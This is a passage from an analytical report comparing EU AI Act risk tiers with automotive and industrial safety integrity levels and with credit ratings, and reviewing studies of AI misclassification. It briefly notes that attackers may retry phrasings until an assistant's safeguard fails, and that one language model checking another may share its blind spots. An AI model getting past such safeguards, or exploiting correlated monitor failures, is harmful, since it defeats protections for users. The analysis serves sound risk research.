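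The first two events involve the same malfunction but have very different levels, because the danger depends on where the car is. Engineers still have to build the braking system to level D, since the same brakes work on the motorway and in the car park. Here ISO 26262 relies on the worst case, as the EU does with general assistants. But the worst case for the brakes doesn't raise the requirement for the headlights, which only have to meet level B.

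Adding the numbers makes more sense here than on a grid with equal bands because the scales are roughly logarithmic. Each step is a multiple of the one before, so adding steps is like multiplying the underlying quantities. Each cell still covers a wide range of risks, however. If each band on a two-way grid covers a tenfold range, two risks in the same cell can differ almost a hundredfold.

The ratings can also be ambiguous. According to Krisper, the standard's examples for E2 are situations that occur a few times a year for most drivers, while those for E3 occur at least once a month for an average driver. It isn't clear where a situation that arises eight times a year belongs. Engineers can rate exposure by duration instead of frequency, which may give a different rating. Krisper says moving from level D to level C can halve the development work, so a company has a strong reason to prefer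 the lower rating.

### Integrity levels as reliability targets

IEC 61508 is a more general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, and ISO 26262 adapts it for cars. The safety integrity levels (SILs) in IEC 61508 apply to safety functions, which are specific actions that prevent or limit an accident, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Each level is a band of failure probabilities, with separate bands for functions that act rarely and those that act often or continuously.

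| Level | Probability of failing when needed, for rarely used functions | Dangerous failures per hour, for frequent or continuous functions |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

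Suppose the pressure in a tank would get dangerously high once every ten years, and the operator will accept an explosion no more than once every 50,000 years. The valve that prevents the explosion may then fail at most once in every 5,000 times it is needed, which falls in the band for SIL 3. Another valve at the same plant might prevent only a minor spill and need SIL 1, and the plant as a whole has no SIL.

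A high safety integrity level (SIL) means that a safety function must be very reliable, whereas a high risk tier means that an AI system may be dangerous. The two are connected because a greater danger calls for a more reliable safeguard. But an SIL gives engineers a target probability of failure, while the EU's list of requirements for high-risk AI systems doesn't state what probability of failure would be low enough.

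The probability bands work best for hardware that wears out or breaks at random. A software fault, by contrast, will usually recur every time the software gets the same input in the same circumstances. IEC 61508 therefore requires more than a low measured failure rate. It also prescribes development and testing methods, which become stricter at higher integrity levels.

### What carries over to AI

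The most useful idea from ISO 26262 is to rate a failure together with the situation in which it happens. On the car industry's scales, the two call centres from the beginning might both get the highest ratings for severity and exposure. But the centre where a dispatcher hears every call could get C1 for controllability, which would put it at level B, while the centre where the ranking alone decides who waits could get C3, which would put it at level D.

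The EU AI Act gives both the same tier, since human supervision doesn't move a system out of the high-risk category. A good argument for this is that the provider of a sorting tool may not know whether dispatchers listen to the calls or accept whatever the screen shows, whereas car makers can reasonably assume an ordinary, attentive driver. Providers would also have an incentive to promise human oversight if doing so lowered their system's level. The deployer is in a better position to rate controllability, as long as someone checks its rating.

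Integrity levels also fit the call-sorting tool fairly well, because it has a specific job and a failure is easy to define: the tool ranks someone in immediate danger too low. In the earlier example, this happened to 4 per cent of such callers and staff missed half of the mistakes, so the combined failure rate was 2 per cent, which is in the numerical range for SIL 1. If staff caught nine mistakes in ten, the rate would fall to 0.4 per cent, in the range for SIL 2, though the call centre would still have to meet the rest of the standard.

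Testing a system against such a target is possible but laborious. To be 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than one in 1,000 cases, testers need about 3,000 representative cases without a failure. For one in 10,000, they need about 30,000. They may have to start again when the provider updates the model, since a change that improves most answers can make a few worse.

A general assistant is much harder to treat this way. Both standards begin with a list of functions and an idea of the conditions in which those functions operate. Car engineers know that drivers park, overtake and drive at night, and can find out roughly how often. The provider of an assistant can't list everything people will ask for, or say what would count as a failure in each case.

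*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes risk modelling for the most advanced AI as at an early stage compared with other safety-critical fields. There is little or no historical data on rare, severe harms, so assessors may have to rely on expert judgment, and methods for using it for this purpose are not well studied.

Some AI companies have adopted the scoring methods without the detailed models behind them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviews one developer's framework, which scores each hazard from 1 to 64 by combining its likelihood, its severity and how easily people can detect or control it. The reviewers gave its risk modelling 9 per cent, partly because the framework doesn't explain how the company arrives at the component scores or how a hazard would lead to harm. If the component scores are only ranks, a score of 48 has the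 same weakness as the scores for the oil well, even though it looks more precise than "high". Legal scholars who have proposed a risk matrix for the AI Act would need to avoid the same weakness.

Attackers also make failure probabilities less informative. A valve's failure probability describes how often it sticks in normal use, and high pressure isn't deliberately timed to coincide with a failure. Someone who wants dangerous information from an assistant, however, may try hundreds of phrasings until one works. A safeguard that stops 99.9 per cent of ordinary test questions could therefore stop a far smaller share of determined attackers, and that share can't be inferred from its failure rate in testing.

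Safety engineers often use several safeguards so that one can fail without causing an accident. ISO 26262 lets them split a demanding integrity level into lower ones for separate parts, provided the parts are independent. Applying this rule to AI could mislead a company that uses one language model to check another, because two models with similar training may fail on the same requests. Two checks that each miss 1 per cent of dangerous cases could then together miss close to 1 per cent, instead of the 1 in 10,000 expected from independent checks.

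Integrity levels may be most useful for a general assistant when applied to particular safeguards. A provider can't easily set a failure rate for "answering questions", but it can set one for recognising a message about a medical emergency and passing it to a person. The safeguard is needed whenever such a message comes in, and it fails if the message isn't passed on. The provider could require this safeguard to be far more reliable than the assistant's spelling or recipes, just as an engineer requires a pressure valve to be more reliable than a plant's ordinary equipment.

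## What a single credit rating captures and what it leaves out

Safety engineers rarely see enough accidents to check whether their categories are right. Credit ratings are easier to check because some borrowers fail to repay their debts every year. An agency such as S&P or Moody's grades a borrower or a bond, and researchers can later count how many in each grade defaulted. They have used these counts to test how well a single grade predicts default and whether a grade means the same thing for different kinds of debt.

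### What a letter grade ranks

S&P's grades run from AAA, the safest, through AA, A, BBB, BB, B and CCC to D, for borrowers that have defaulted. Grades of BBB and above are called investment grade, and lower ones speculative grade, or junk. Moody's uses a similar scale with slightly different letters.

S&P Global's *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025) describes the ratings as a view of how borrowers rank by default risk. The study gives default rates for companies, including banks and insurers, from 1981 to 2024.

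| Grade at the start of the year | Average share defaulting within the year | Lowest year | Highest year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| AA | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.38% |
| A | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.38% |
| BBB | 0.14% | 0.00% | 0.99% |
| BB | 0.56% | 0.00% | 4.24% |
| B | 2.93% | 0.25% | 13.84% |
| CCC or lower | 26.12% | 0.00% | 49.46% |

On average, companies with lower ratings default more often, but the steps between grades are uneven. The default rate is four times as high for BB as for BBB, and nine times as high for CCC as for B. A grade also doesn't stand for a fixed probability of default. Among companies rated B, 0.25 per cent defaulted in 2007 and 10.87 per cent in 2009. In 1982, companies rated BB even defaulted more often than those rated B.

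The agencies also measure slightly different things. S&P's ratings of borrowers mainly reflect the probability of default, while Moody's ratings aim to reflect expected loss, which is that probability multiplied by the share of the money lenders would lose. Suppose two bonds each have a 2 per cent chance of default, but one is secured on a building and would still repay 80 per cent, while the other would repay 40 per cent. Their expected losses are 0.4 and 1.2 per cent. Because bonds from the same company can differ in how much they would repay after a default, agencies often give them different grades.

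### What depends on the grade

Many rules and contracts refer to ratings, so a grade can have large consequences. Basel II, a set of international banking rules from 2004, made the capital a bank needs for a loan depend on the borrower's rating. Under its standard approach, a bank lending $100 million to a company needed $1.6 million of capital if the company was rated AA, $4 million if A, $8 million if BBB or BB, and $12 million if B. A downgrade of one notch, from AA− to A+, could multiply the requirement by two and a half.

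Regulation also discourages insurers, and to a lesser extent pension funds, from holding junk bonds, according to the journal Review of Finance. Investment funds write similar limits into their mandates, the contracts that set what a manager can buy. A company whose rating falls from BBB to BB can lose some of its lenders even if its finances have barely changed.

These uses assume that a grade means the same thing wherever it appears, and the agencies encouraged that assumption. In 2011 the president of S&P told the US House of Representatives that the company had always had "one scale, a consistent scale" that it tried to use for all kinds of debt.

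### Two kinds of risk on one scale

Hilscher and Wilson (2017), in *Credit Ratings and Credit Risk*, tested how well S&P's ratings of American companies predict failure. They compared the ratings with a "failure score", which they calculated from public information. The score combines accounting figures, such as debts and profits, with stock market data, such as how much the share price fluctuates. A standard formula turns it into a probability:

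probability of failure = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The failure score predicted failures clearly better than the ratings did, even though the agencies employ analysts and can ask a company for confidential information, while anyone with a computer can calculate the score.

A failure score can distinguish between two companies that are both rated B, but this finer detail isn't the main reason it predicts failure better than ratings do. Hilscher and Wilson cut the score into as many categories as there are ratings, and it still predicted failure better.

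They argue that ratings also contain information about what they call "failure beta", which is how much a company's probability of failure rises when failure becomes more likely for companies in general. This matters to anyone who especially wants to avoid losses in bad times. Companies with worse ratings tend to have higher failure betas. Failure beta is also related to the price of credit default swaps, a form of insurance against default, and to the extra return investors demand for bearing the risk.

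Suppose a food company has a 2 per cent chance of default every year, and a builder of luxury hotels has a 1 per cent chance in nine years out of ten and an 11 per cent chance in the tenth, when there is a recession. The builder's average is also 2 per cent (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11). Most investors would rather lend to the food company, because the builder is most likely to default when their other investments are doing badly and they may have lost their jobs.

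A single scale can't show both a company's probability of default and its exposure to recessions. If the two companies get the same grade, the grade leaves out the builder's exposure to recessions. If the builder gets a lower grade, the scale no longer ranks companies by their probability of default. A third company with a steady 2.5 per cent chance of default might belong above or below the builder, depending on how much someone minds losses in a recession. Hilscher and Wilson conclude that no one measure can capture all the relevant information.

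There is good evidence that ratings reflect failure beta, but that may not fully explain why they perform poorly. Agencies also try not to change ratings often, so a score that uses this month's share price will react faster to bad news. The test with equal numbers of categories rules out coarseness as the main cause, so splitting each grade in two wouldn't have helped much, but slowness could still be part of the problem.

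### Why it matters whether bonds default together

Suppose an investor owns 100 bonds, each with a 2 per cent chance of default this year. The investor should expect two defaults on average, however the bonds are connected. The chance of a really bad year is another matter. If the defaults are independent, the probability of k defaults is

C(100, k) × 0.02^k × 0.98^(100−k)

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k bonds out of 100. Adding this up for every k from ten to 100 gives about 0.003 per cent, or 3 in 100,000.

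| How the defaults are connected | Average defaults per year | Chance of ten or more |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2 | 0.003% |
| Each bond is like the hotel builder's | 2 | 6.7% |
| All default together or none do | 2 | 2% |

In the middle row, the defaults are independent once we know whether there is a recession, which happens one year in ten. The chance of ten or more defaults is 67 per cent in a recession and practically zero in an ordinary year. Ten or more defaults are therefore more likely than if all the bonds defaulted together. But an investor whose bonds all default together loses all 100, while one who holds the builders' bonds would typically lose about 11 in a recession.

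Hilscher and Wilson use economist Robert Merton's 1974 model to connect failure beta to joint default. In the model, a company defaults when its assets are worth less than its debts. If the assets of many companies rise and fall with the economy, the companies are more likely to default in the same year.

Capital rules based on credit ratings can encourage banks to buy bonds that tend to default in recessions. These bonds usually pay more interest than others with the same grade, so if both require the same amount of capital, a bank can increase its profits by buying more of them. Many banks may then buy the same sort of bond and get into trouble together. This can happen even if the ratings accurately reflect each bond's average chance of default.

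### The same grade for different kinds of debt

A single scale also has to cover very different borrowers. *Credit Ratings Across Asset Classes* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Hund, 2017) uses Moody's data from 1980 to 2010 to test whether a grade meant the same thing for companies, American municipalities, national governments, financial firms and structured finance. Structured finance means securities that banks create by pooling loans, such as mortgages, and dividing up the payments.

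The table shows some of their results, taken from the summary in Review of Finance. The accuracy ratio measures how well ratings order the bonds within one class, and would be zero if the agency had assigned the ratings at random.

| Class of debt | A-rated bonds that defaulted | Accuracy ratio, all grades | Downgrades minus upgrades, A-rated bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 0.51% | 0.40 | 12.39% |
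| Municipalities | 0.00% | 0.44 | −48.11% |
| National governments | 0.00% | 0.36 | −17.71% |
| Financial firms | 4.13% | 0.30 | −2.25% |
| Structured finance | 26.97% | 0.16 | 36.39% |

More than a quarter of the A-rated structured securities defaulted, a rate over fifty times that of A-rated corporate bonds. The accuracy ratio was also lowest for structured finance, so an investor who distrusted those grades couldn't correct them by lowering each one a few steps. The negative figures for municipalities and national governments mean Moody's later raised more of their A ratings than it lowered, which suggests it had been too harsh.

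The exact figures depend on the data. *All credit ratings not created equal* (2011), a Rice University report on an earlier version of the study, gives default rates of 1.83 per cent for A-rated corporate bonds and 0.49 per cent for municipal ones, both higher than in the final version. Even the final version covers only a sample of municipal bonds. But the structured finance figure hardly changed between versions, and no plausible revision would eliminate the large difference between it and the bond figures.

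Part of the gap is due to the 2007–2010 crisis, when many structured securities failed. In the study, rating changes differed most between classes during those years, but they also differed at other times. The results held up after adjusting for each bond's issue date, size, interest rate and remaining term.

In May 2015, Moody's rated Microsoft Aaa and the city of Chicago Baa2, eight steps lower. Bond Case Briefs' *Muni Default History Poses a Ratings Riddle* (2015) suggests that Chicago was the safer long-term investment, judging by the default histories of corporate and municipal bonds. This probably understates Chicago's risk, because its growing pension debts made it unlike a typical city. But the example still shows how little an investor could learn by comparing a corporate grade with a municipal one.

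### Why the grades differed

The researchers' main explanation is that bond issuers pay for their own ratings. This gives agencies a reason to be generous, especially where they can earn more. The most generous grades went to the kinds of debt that were most profitable to rate. In 2005, the agencies earned two and a half times as much from rating structured finance as from rating corporate bonds. They earned less from municipalities and national governments than from companies.

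They also consider two other explanations, but neither fits the pattern of ratings. The first is that agencies disagree more about debt that is hard to assess, which lets an issuer shop around for the highest rating. Municipal ratings should then have been generous, because cities' accounts vary so much that they are hard to compare, but they were among the harshest. The second is that insurers press agencies for high grades so that they can hold more kinds of bonds. That would have raised grades for every class of debt, but grades were too high only for some classes at some times.

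Their case for the influence of money is plausible, but it rests on a pattern across only five broad classes of debt. Structured securities were also newer and more complicated than the others, so an entirely honest agency might have made large mistakes in rating them. The published paper allows for something like this, naming differences in the underlying risks as a cause alongside the agencies' incentives.

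The two causes need different remedies. Changing who pays for ratings might reduce deliberate generosity, but it wouldn't help anyone compare a city, which can raise taxes, with a pool of mortgages.

### The collapse of structured ratings

The simplest structured security shows why the mortgage pools were so hard to grade. Suppose a bank puts the 100 bonds from the earlier example into a pool and sells the payments in two slices, called tranches. Investors in the junior tranche bear the losses from the first nine defaults, so investors in the senior tranche lose money only if ten or more bonds default.

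If defaults are independent, the senior tranche has a 0.003 per cent chance of a loss in a year, which is between the averages for AAA and AA in S&P's figures for companies. If every bond is like the hotel builder's, the chance is 6.7 per cent, between the averages for B and CCC. The bonds have the same average risk in both cases. An agency that graded all 100 bonds correctly but misjudged how likely they were to default together could still give the senior tranche nearly the best grade when it deserved nearly the worst.

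The risks of American mortgages turned out to be closely connected. When house prices fell across the country, many borrowers owed more than their homes were worth and could neither sell nor refinance. Banks had made collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) by pooling tranches of earlier mortgage securities and slicing them again. The fall in house prices hit all the tranches together, so the second round of pooling gave much less protection than it seemed to.

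*The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) compared Moody's ratings of every structured tranche since 1983 with its ratings of corporate bonds. Banks had designed many of the newer products to obtain high ratings, and Moody's had graded them using simulations of future payments, which could easily be wrong. Securities backed by first mortgages or home equity loans accounted for 64 per cent of the downgrades in 2007 and 2008. CDOs made from other asset-backed securities had some of the most severe downgrades. Merrill Lynch underwrote 30 AAA tranches of this kind in 2007, and 27 of them were later rated junk.

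"Structured finance" was itself too broad a category. Cornaggia and her colleagues found no defaults among structured securities backed by public finance, but many among those backed by mortgages and other loans. The failures are therefore weak evidence about ratings of ordinary companies. deHaan (2016) points out in *Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings* that the agencies rate companies and mortgage securities in separate departments, which have different economics and incentives. The agencies were in effect using one set of letters for the work of several quite different businesses.

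### Why people still use ratings

Ratings still rank ordinary companies well by default risk, which is their main purpose. S&P measures this with the Gini ratio, which is 100 per cent if every company that defaults had a lower rating than every company that survives, and zero if the ratings are no better than chance. The average is 82.9 per cent over one year and 69.2 per cent over seven. The one-year figure means that, for a randomly chosen pair of one company that defaults and one that doesn't, the one that defaults had the lower rating about 91 per cent of the time, counting a tie as half.

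Some of these defaults were easy to predict. Of the 130 companies that had ratings at the start of 2024 and defaulted during the year, 97 were already rated CCC or lower. S&P is also evaluating its own ratings, and its study leaves out municipal and structured debt, which caused most of the problems with comparing ratings. But defaults are public events, and other agencies get similar results. The *Global Cumulative Default Rate Study* (2026) from KBRA, a smaller agency, finds that KBRA's junk ratings had nearly 18 times the default rate of its investment-grade ratings over ten years.

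Ratings are fairly stable too. In an average year, 72 per cent of S&P's corporate ratings don't change, and most downgrades are only one or two small steps. Stability makes ratings slower to reflect bad news, but it is useful when contracts depend on the ratings. A pension fund that had to sell a bond whenever a daily score crossed a line would pay a lot in trading costs, and might have to sell just when everyone else was selling.

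*Are Ratings the Worst Form of Credit Assessment* (2018) presents a model that outperforms ratings and two well-known alternatives. Its estimated default probabilities come close to the number of companies that later default. But the model was developed for publicly traded companies, and a city or a family firm has no share price. The rating scale is both useful and misleading because an agency can use the same letters for all of these borrowers.

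Ratings are also easy to use. An investor can sort a thousand bonds by rating in a few seconds, and a fund's trustees can write "nothing below BBB" into a contract without knowing any statistics. According to *The Use of Credit Ratings in the Delegated Management of Fixed Income Assets*, funds' mandates referred to ratings more and more often both before and after the 2008 crisis. One possible explanation it offers is that sophisticated investors never lost confidence in the kinds of ratings that hadn't failed.

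This might only mean that people keep using ratings because rules require it. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Israelsen (2018) tested that idea by studying what happened in 2010, when Moody's recalibrated its scale to make municipal ratings more comparable with others. The recalibration didn't change the cities' finances, but investors responded to the new ratings anyway, apart from any effect of regulation, so the letters must have influenced how they judged risk. This is good evidence that people find ratings useful, and that some rely on the letter more than they should.

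### How regulators reduced their reliance on ratings

After the crisis, the US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules and to make rating agencies use each symbol consistently for all kinds of debt. Removing the references would have been less necessary if the consistency requirement had worked well.

Removing ratings from the rules was difficult because regulators had to replace them. In 2013, American bank regulators adopted a standard approach that gave most loans to companies the same risk weight, so a bank needed the same capital to lend to a company with an AAA rating as to one close to bankruptcy. This ended the dependence on rating agencies, but it also discarded information that had usually been right.

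In 2009, American insurance regulators stopped using agency ratings for securities backed by home mortgages, where the ratings had failed. They hired PIMCO, an investment company, to estimate the losses on each security instead. This was more precise than a letter rating but took more work, and the regulators did not change how they treated other debt.

Bond Case Briefs reported that the rule on consistent symbols took effect in June 2015. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Hund expected such rules to be difficult to put into practice. An agency can promise to use one definition of A for companies and cities, but it has to forecast defaults to apply that definition, and its forecasts can err in different ways for each. Consistency is also hard to check when defaults are rare. S&P Global reports an average one-year default rate of 0.028 per cent for American public borrowers outside housing, or fewer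 than three in 10,000.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The EU AI Act's high-risk tier covers both unfair hiring and delayed ambulances, just as an A rating covered both city bonds and pools of mortgages. A single label may suit AI risk even less than credit risk, because credit ratings all concern the same event, a failure to repay. Hilscher and Wilson's result suggests that dividing the high-risk tier into five smaller tiers would help little if each still mixed several kinds of harm.

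Failures that happen together matter for AI too. Suppose 100 emergency call centres each have a 2 per cent chance of a serious software failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, neighbouring centres can usually take over the calls. If all 100 centres use the same model, a faulty update could disable them all at once, leaving none to take over. The sorting tool has the same tier whether one centre uses it or all of them do.

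The rating agencies' incentives also have a parallel in AI risk tiers. An issuer has to pay an agency and hope for a good grade, but the provider of an AI system usually chooses the tier itself. An authority can correct that choice.

Credit agencies can grade a company's secured bonds higher than its unsecured ones, because the holders face different losses if the company defaults. A rule that assigns one tier to a whole AI assistant makes no such distinction. The equivalent would be separate grades for suggesting recipes and screening job applicants.

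AI risk tiers are harder to check than credit ratings, and this is where the comparison between them is weakest. S&P counted 145 corporate defaults in 2024, and S&P Global's *Defaults Down, Credit Quality Up* reports 19 per cent fewer in 2025. Counting them takes some judgement, since nearly 60 per cent of the 2024 defaults were deals in which a struggling borrower persuaded its lenders to accept less than it had promised. But each default has a date and a borrower with a known rating, so researchers were able to discover that A-rated mortgage securities were much riskier than A-rated companies. Most harms from AI leave no such record. For example, a job applicant whom a hiring tool unfairly ranks 180th will probably receive only a rejection email.

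## How often AI systems are put in the wrong tier

Nobody knows what share of AI systems are in the wrong risk tier. The EU's rules for classifying high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027, so authorities have made no decisions under them for researchers to count. The existing studies look at drafts of the law, one-sentence case descriptions, employees' own projects and scenarios that a language model made up. Their figures of 40, 34 and 31 per cent measure different things, so they can't be compared directly.

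### Four kinds of misclassification

People use "misclassification" for at least four problems. For a tool that summarises job applications, they would look like this:

- Unclear rule: a careful reader of the Act can't tell which tier the tool belongs to.
- Disagreement: two lawyers read the same description of the tool and choose different tiers.
- Legal error: the provider treats the tool as minimal-risk, although an expert or a court would say that the rule makes it high-risk.
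- Mismatch with harm: everyone applies the rule correctly, but the tool does much more or much less damage than its tier suggests.

Clearer wording would reduce unclear cases and disagreement, and probably legal errors. It wouldn't help when a system's tier doesn't match its risk, because a clear list can still leave out a dangerous use.

Agreement is also weak evidence that a classification is right. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four people sorted the Act's 87 requirements for high-risk systems into categories. They agreed most on which requirements concerned documentation (0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and least on which ones pointed to risks specific to AI. The paper warns that agreement among people with the same professional background shows consistency, not a correct reading of the law. The same warning applies to lawyers who assign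 systems to tiers.

### How many systems the rules left unclear

In March 2023, appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, tried to classify 106 business systems under the drafts of the Act (*Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*, appliedAI, 2023). It classified 19 systems (18 per cent) as high-risk and 44 (42 per cent) as low-risk, found that one might be illegal, and could not clearly classify the other 42 (40 per cent). The high-risk share could therefore have been from 18 to 58 per cent, compared with the European Commission's estimate of 5 to 15 per cent.

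The share of unclear cases varied by business function. Seven of the ten systems for accounting and finance were unclear, compared with one of the ten for human resources, where the other nine were high-risk. In marketing and sales, 13 of the 14 were low-risk. One likely reason for the doubts in accounting and finance is that the law requires companies to look for money laundering and fraud, and the drafts didn't say whether a company doing so was acting on behalf of the police. It was also unclear how allocating a task to a worker differs from recommending one, and whether AI used for a safety-critical task is still a "safety component" if a backup would take over when it failed.

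The 40 per cent figure measures how unclear the drafts were to appliedAI and its partner companies. It isn't an error rate, since nobody had assigned these systems a tier that could be wrong. The sample consisted of publicly described examples from general office functions and left out AI inside products and most industry-specific uses, whereas the Commission's estimate was for AI systems in general. The two sets of figures therefore contradict each other less than they seem to.

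appliedAI also reported that, judging by its discussions with EU institutions, most of the unclear cases could end up in the lower tier. The true high-risk share in the sample may therefore have been closer to 18 per cent than to 58. Lawmakers and the Commission have since tried to settle some of the doubts, for instance by rewriting the definition of a safety component. A new count would probably find fewer unclear systems, but there doesn't seem to be one.

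### When people classify the same systems

Hanif, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Tough Decisions?*, asked 16 people, seven with a legal background and nine with a technical one, to assign AI systems to the four tiers of the draft Act. Each person classified four systems using only the Act, then another four using a decision tree, a series of questions that leads to a tier. The researchers rotated the systems so that some people classified each one with the tree and others without it.

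Four of the eight systems were clear cases, such as a spam filter and a chatbot, and earlier writers had found the other four difficult. The researchers measured accuracy only on the clear cases, using their own reading of the draft as the right answer. The table converts their percentages into numbers of answers. The agreement scores again run from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement.

| Group | Correct on clear cases, without tree | Correct on clear cases, with tree | Agreement on clear cases, without → with tree | Agreement on difficult cases, without → with tree |
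|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal background | 10 of 14 (71%) | 11 of 14 (79%) | 0.51 → 0.43 | 0.20 → 0.12 |
| Technical background | 11 of 18 (61%) | 12 of 18 (67%) | 0.27 → 0.45 | 0.16 → −0.03 |
| Everyone | 21 of 32 (66%) | 23 of 32 (72%) | 0.32 → 0.44 | 0.23 → 0.09 |

Hanif and colleagues conclude that the tree makes people more accurate, but each group gave just one more correct answer with it. Since everyone used the tree second, practice alone could explain the improvement. The difference between lawyers and non-lawyers is also only a few answers.

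More worryingly, people without the tree got 34 per cent of the clear cases wrong. A company would presumably do better with a real product, since it would know far more than one sentence about it and would spend longer than the minute and a half these people averaged. But the result suggests that someone in a hurry cannot reliably classify even simple systems by reading the Act.

On the difficult cases, people agreed little more than chance would predict, and even less with the tree. Some disagreement was to be expected, because the researchers considered two tiers defensible for a robot that helps treat children with autism (high or limited) and for software that transcribes speech (high or minimal). The robot could belong in both tiers at once, because the Act's transparency duties can also apply to a high-risk system.

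Hanif (2023), in *Enhancing AI Systems Classification Framework*, the master's thesis behind the paper, blames the difficulty partly on unclear terms and partly on missing context. For example, the description of the transcription software doesn't specify whether it transcribes podcasts or witness statements, so two people who imagine different uses can choose different tiers without either of them misreading the law. A fuller description would fix this problem, which more legal training would not.

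These numbers are small, and the draft has changed since 2023. No one seems to have published a test in which several national authorities classify the same systems. That would be the most useful measure of whether firms in different EU countries can expect the same classification.

### When people classify their own systems

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff. Each used a web tool based on the final text of the Act to classify an AI system. The researchers watched 11 in a pilot, then had the other 67 use the tool alone and fill in a questionnaire.

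In the main phase, 21 of the 67 (31 per cent) reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of them named the question of whether one of about 20 existing product laws covers the system and requires an outside body to assess it. Answering it takes detailed knowledge of each law, which most engineers have no reason to have.

The study doesn't give an error rate. It records how confident people felt and where they had trouble, but doesn't compare their answers with an expert's. People may also make some of the worst mistakes without reporting any difficulty. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that someone who knows the term "safety component" from machinery law could apply the wrong definition without noticing. That person would misclassify the system and have no difficulty to report.

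In the pilot, when the tool asked about prohibited practices, several people thought about how someone might misuse their system rather than what it was for, and they often misclassified it as a result. Such mistakes would tend to make a system look more dangerous than it is under the rule.

People in the pilot were more confident when their system had a clear purpose, and often struggled when it had many functions or was still in development. This is what one would expect if the single label fits narrow products better than general ones, and the participants were classifying real systems they knew well. But the observation comes from 11 sessions at one company, and nobody measured whether people with general-purpose systems made more mistakes.

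Better support helps up to a point. Half of the pilot participants who answered a follow-up survey agreed they felt confident using the tool without help. In the main phase, people rated access to an expert very highly, but only 9 per cent clicked to see the expert's contact details. Schnitzer and colleagues suggest that an expert is very useful to the minority who need one. A company would still have to find the people who need an expert but don't realise it.

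### When language models choose the tier

Firms may increasingly ask a language model which tier applies. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026) built a test for such models with 339 short scenarios. People wrote the decision rules and instructions, and the language model gpt-oss-120b generated the scenarios. The researchers specified the tier for each scenario and used that tier as the right answer. They checked the scenarios' quality themselves and say that legal experts still need to validate them.

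They then ran the test on one system, which looked up relevant articles of the Act and passed them to a medium-sized model from the French company Mistral.

| Tier | Scenarios | Share that the system identified | Share of the system's answers for this tier that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 89% | 86% |
| High-risk | 86 | 88% | 82% |
| Limited-risk | 84 | 88% | 51% |
| Minimal-risk | 99 | 29% | 97% |

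The system classified about 71 per cent of scenarios correctly. It missed about one in eight high-risk scenarios, but most of its mistakes were minimal-risk systems placed in a higher tier, usually limited-risk.

Many of these mistakes may not matter, because the Act doesn't define "limited risk". *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) reports on a contest between AI assistants in which a judge faulted one for using the term without explaining that the Act doesn't define it. Davvetas and colleagues had to supply their own definition and based it partly on Article 10, which sets data requirements for high-risk systems. A model that followed the Act closely could therefore have lost marks.

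The results for the prohibited and high-risk tiers are probably too good. One scenario describes a system that nudges shoppers to buy products with high profit margins "without their conscious awareness", which is close to the wording of the ban. A real provider would be more likely to advertise "in-store audio marketing". The test measures whether a model can recognise the Act's language, which is easier than working out from marketing what a product does. Newer and larger models would presumably score higher, but the answers they have to match would still come from a language model's instructions.

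### Why a provider might choose a lower tier

The mistakes so far have been honest, but providers classify their own systems, and a lower tier saves them money. Gasiola and colleagues warn that this could encourage "risk hacking", in which a provider chooses whichever risk measure gives the lowest figure. A provider could even change the features being measured while the actual danger stays the same.

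In their clearest example, a provider deliberately collects little data. If it estimates the probability of harm only from past harms and has recorded none, it can report zero risk, however severe the harm would be.

Suppose a call-sorting tool causes harm in one call in 1,000. A provider that tests it on 200 calls has an 82 per cent chance of seeing no harm, while one that tests it on 3,000 calls has only a 5 per cent chance. The provider that tests less is therefore much more likely to report a perfect record. A regulator could reverse this incentive by asking for the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence range for the rate of harm. If testing found no harm, that figure would be about 1.5 per cent after 200 calls and about 0.1 per cent after 3,000, so the provider of a safe system would benefit from testing more.

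This sort of manipulation matters most where the Act requires a judgment about probability, as in some of the bans and in the risk management of high-risk systems. It is less useful for leaving the high-risk tier, because the exemption from that tier depends on the system's task. A provider seeking the exemption has more to gain from describing the task in careful terms. It could call a summary of job applications "preparatory" even if recruiters read nothing else before deciding whom to interview.

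Gasiola and colleagues make a reasonable argument about incentives, but they don't document a firm that has done any of this or show how common the behaviour would be.

### What documentation and registration can catch

A provider that claims the exemption has to write down its assessment before selling the system and register the system in the EU database. The Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement in its plan to simplify the Act, but the law firm A&O Shearman reports that the European Parliament and the Council restored it. In the final amendment, the Parliament and Council call registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

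Registration gives authorities a list of systems that providers say are less dangerous than they appear, which is a sensible place to begin inspections. Documentation records the provider's reasons at the time of the assessment, so the provider can't easily come up with better ones after a complaint. But authorities see the assessment only if they ask for it.

However, these duties apply only if the provider accepts that its system is on the list of high-risk uses and then claims an exemption. A provider that decides its system isn't on the list has nothing to register. Many of appliedAI's unclear cases were of this kind. For example, a firm might argue that the entry on employment doesn't cover its software because the software recommends tasks and doesn't allocate them. The database won't include that software, even if the firm is wrong.

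Authorities also need staff to read the assessments. The Parliament and Council cited delays in setting up national authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. If few authorities ask for the documents, a weak assessment will protect a provider about as well as a good one.

### Why a firm in doubt might choose a higher tier

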